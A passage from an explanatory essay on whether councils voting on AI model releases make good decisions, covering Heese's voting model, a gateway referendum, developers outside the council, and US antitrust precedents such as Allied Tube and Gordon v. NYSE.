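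Suppose the vote can block only the widest release. If the votes carried no information, the developer would always release as widely as the rules allowed, so one more vote could matter only by deciding whether the widest release was allowed. Voters who were unsure about the model would then follow their own evidence, and the votes would carry information after all. Heese assumes that voters' starting beliefs vary enough that some voters are unsure in this way.

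Giving the vote more binding power can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the rules require a wide release if over 85% of voters say yes and a narrow one otherwise. If the model is safe, perhaps 60% of voters see reassuring evidence and vote yes. With many voters, the developer can tell from the 60% that the model is safe, but it must still choose a narrow release.

Heese therefore compares procedures by the worst result they could produce in any equilibrium, whatever the pattern of beliefs and evidence, as a share of what a fully informed decision-maker would achieve. Let the decision-maker think at the start that the model is 80% likely to be safe, and let the smallest step at either end of the scale be 10%. A safe release brings a gain in proportion to its width, and a dangerous one brings an equal loss. Heese's formulas then give these guarantees for a very large body:

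| What the vote decides | Worst case if the model is safe | Worst case if it is dangerous | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (advice only) | full release | full release | at most 75% |
| Whether to allow the widest release | 90% release | no release | 90% |
| Whether there is any release, by simple majority | full release | 10% release | 97.5% |

Heese calls the last of these a gateway referendum. If it fails, the status quo stays. If it passes, the decision-maker must change the status quo but may choose by how much. Both procedures lose little, because the vote controls only one end of the scale and the decision-maker can use what it has learned to choose among the remaining options.

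An ordinary majority vote that fully bound the developer would do even better. With enough voters, Condorcet's jury theorem applies in this model, and the vote leads to the right result in every equilibrium. But Heese finds that this result depends on complete enforcement. Suppose the vote binds with 95% probability and the developer decides freely otherwise. If the outcome of the vote is nearly certain, a ballot matters mainly because it influences the developer's beliefs when the developer decides freely. Voters who think the developer is too eager to release may then vote for a pause regardless of their evidence, and a large majority can block a safe model.

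This happens only for some patterns of beliefs and evidence, and other equilibria may give the right result. Still, the finding is a reason for a council whose authority is in doubt to claim less authority. It might rule only on publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo, and leave the developer to decide how to offer the model on its own servers.

Two features of Heese's model limit how far a council can rely on it. Its guarantees hold as the number of voters grows without limit, so they fit a ballot of thousands of researchers better than a council of five. The model also treats the loss as proportional to the width of the release. If giving a dangerous AI model to even a few users could cause a disaster, the gateway's worst case, a 10% release, is a serious failure.

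The remaining difficulty is that the decision-maker has to care about safety. In Heese's model, it wants a wide release if the AI model is safe and no release if it is dangerous. Heese shows that the results still hold when some voters want the opposite, as long as voters' overall response to stronger incentives runs in one direction. But a developer that profits from releasing even a dangerous AI model would respond to a ban on the widest release by choosing the next widest, at 90%.

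The gateway works better against such a developer. The developer cannot release anything if the vote fails, and it releases the model in full if the vote passes, so the procedure becomes a plain majority vote between release and a pause. But Heese's version also requires some release after a yes vote. If the developer could withhold the model at that point, equilibria in which it does not learn the truth would return. An AI council could hardly order a company to release a model the company had come to doubt, so the council would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

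### Developers that never join

A vote cannot bind a company outside the council. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) relayed reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had advised President Trump against the planned standards body. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the body's first round of evaluations, although its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which covers more of the industry but gives nobody a vote on releases.

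A few developers outside the vote can undo much of its benefit. In the earlier example of five developers that could each publish a harmful model, obeying a majority vote cut the chance of publication from 58% to 3%. If a sixth developer decides alone, with the same 16% chance of error, the chance of publication rises to 18%. With three such developers, it rises to 42%.

The chance that someone else will release a similar model is not a reason for the council to release more readily if the two models are close substitutes. Suppose that the council requires an 80% chance of safety, as before, and that an outsider has a 60% chance of releasing an equivalent model during the pause. The pause then prevents only 40% of the expected harm, but it also deprives the public of only 40% of the expected benefit, because people can use the other model if it is released. The threshold remains 80% because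 the harm prevented and the benefit lost shrink by the same proportion.

The developer gives up its sales whatever the outsider does, and it may permanently lose customers to a rival that never joined. The vote therefore does less for the public while costing the developer at least as much, which makes leaving more tempting. Each departure adds another outsider and gives the remaining developers more reason to leave.

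The threshold should change if the models differ. If the outsider's model has weaker safeguards, a pause may push customers towards it, which is a reason to release the safer model. A pause still prevents the harm from the paused model when each additional model adds its own risk, for example by giving attackers another system to exploit.

### Rivals that vote on each other's products

Members of the planned standards body compete with one another, so an agreement to hold back a product could break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A vote by two developers to keep a third one's model off the market looks much more like an agreement than one company's independent decision to delay its own model, which is not an agreement.

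The Supreme Court considered a similar vote in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose electrical code many US governments adopt as law. It was deciding whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

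The steel makers had followed the association's rules and argued that they were only trying to influence laws, which the Constitution protects. The Court refused to shield them from liability. The case shows that the result of a simple majority vote depends heavily on who can get a seat, and that following the voting rules is not a defence if competitors have taken control of the vote.

A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 the Court rejected an argument by the National Society of Professional Engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Courts are usually more lenient towards technical standards that are open, based on evidence and do not favour particular companies. Most standards bodies operate without trouble.

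A council can reduce the risk by giving most seats to members that do not compete with the developer, and by having rival developers abstain. On the council of five, only the developer makes AI models, so no member votes on a competitor's product. A published safety standard that applies equally to everyone is also easier to defend than a separate vote on each model.

Making a vote binding tends to increase the legal risk. If a standards body only publishes advice, developers can ignore it, and a court is less likely to see a restraint of trade. The restraint is plain if members forfeit large deposits whenever they release a product that their rivals voted against.

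Government supervision can ease this conflict. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise them. According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight for their standards body, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.
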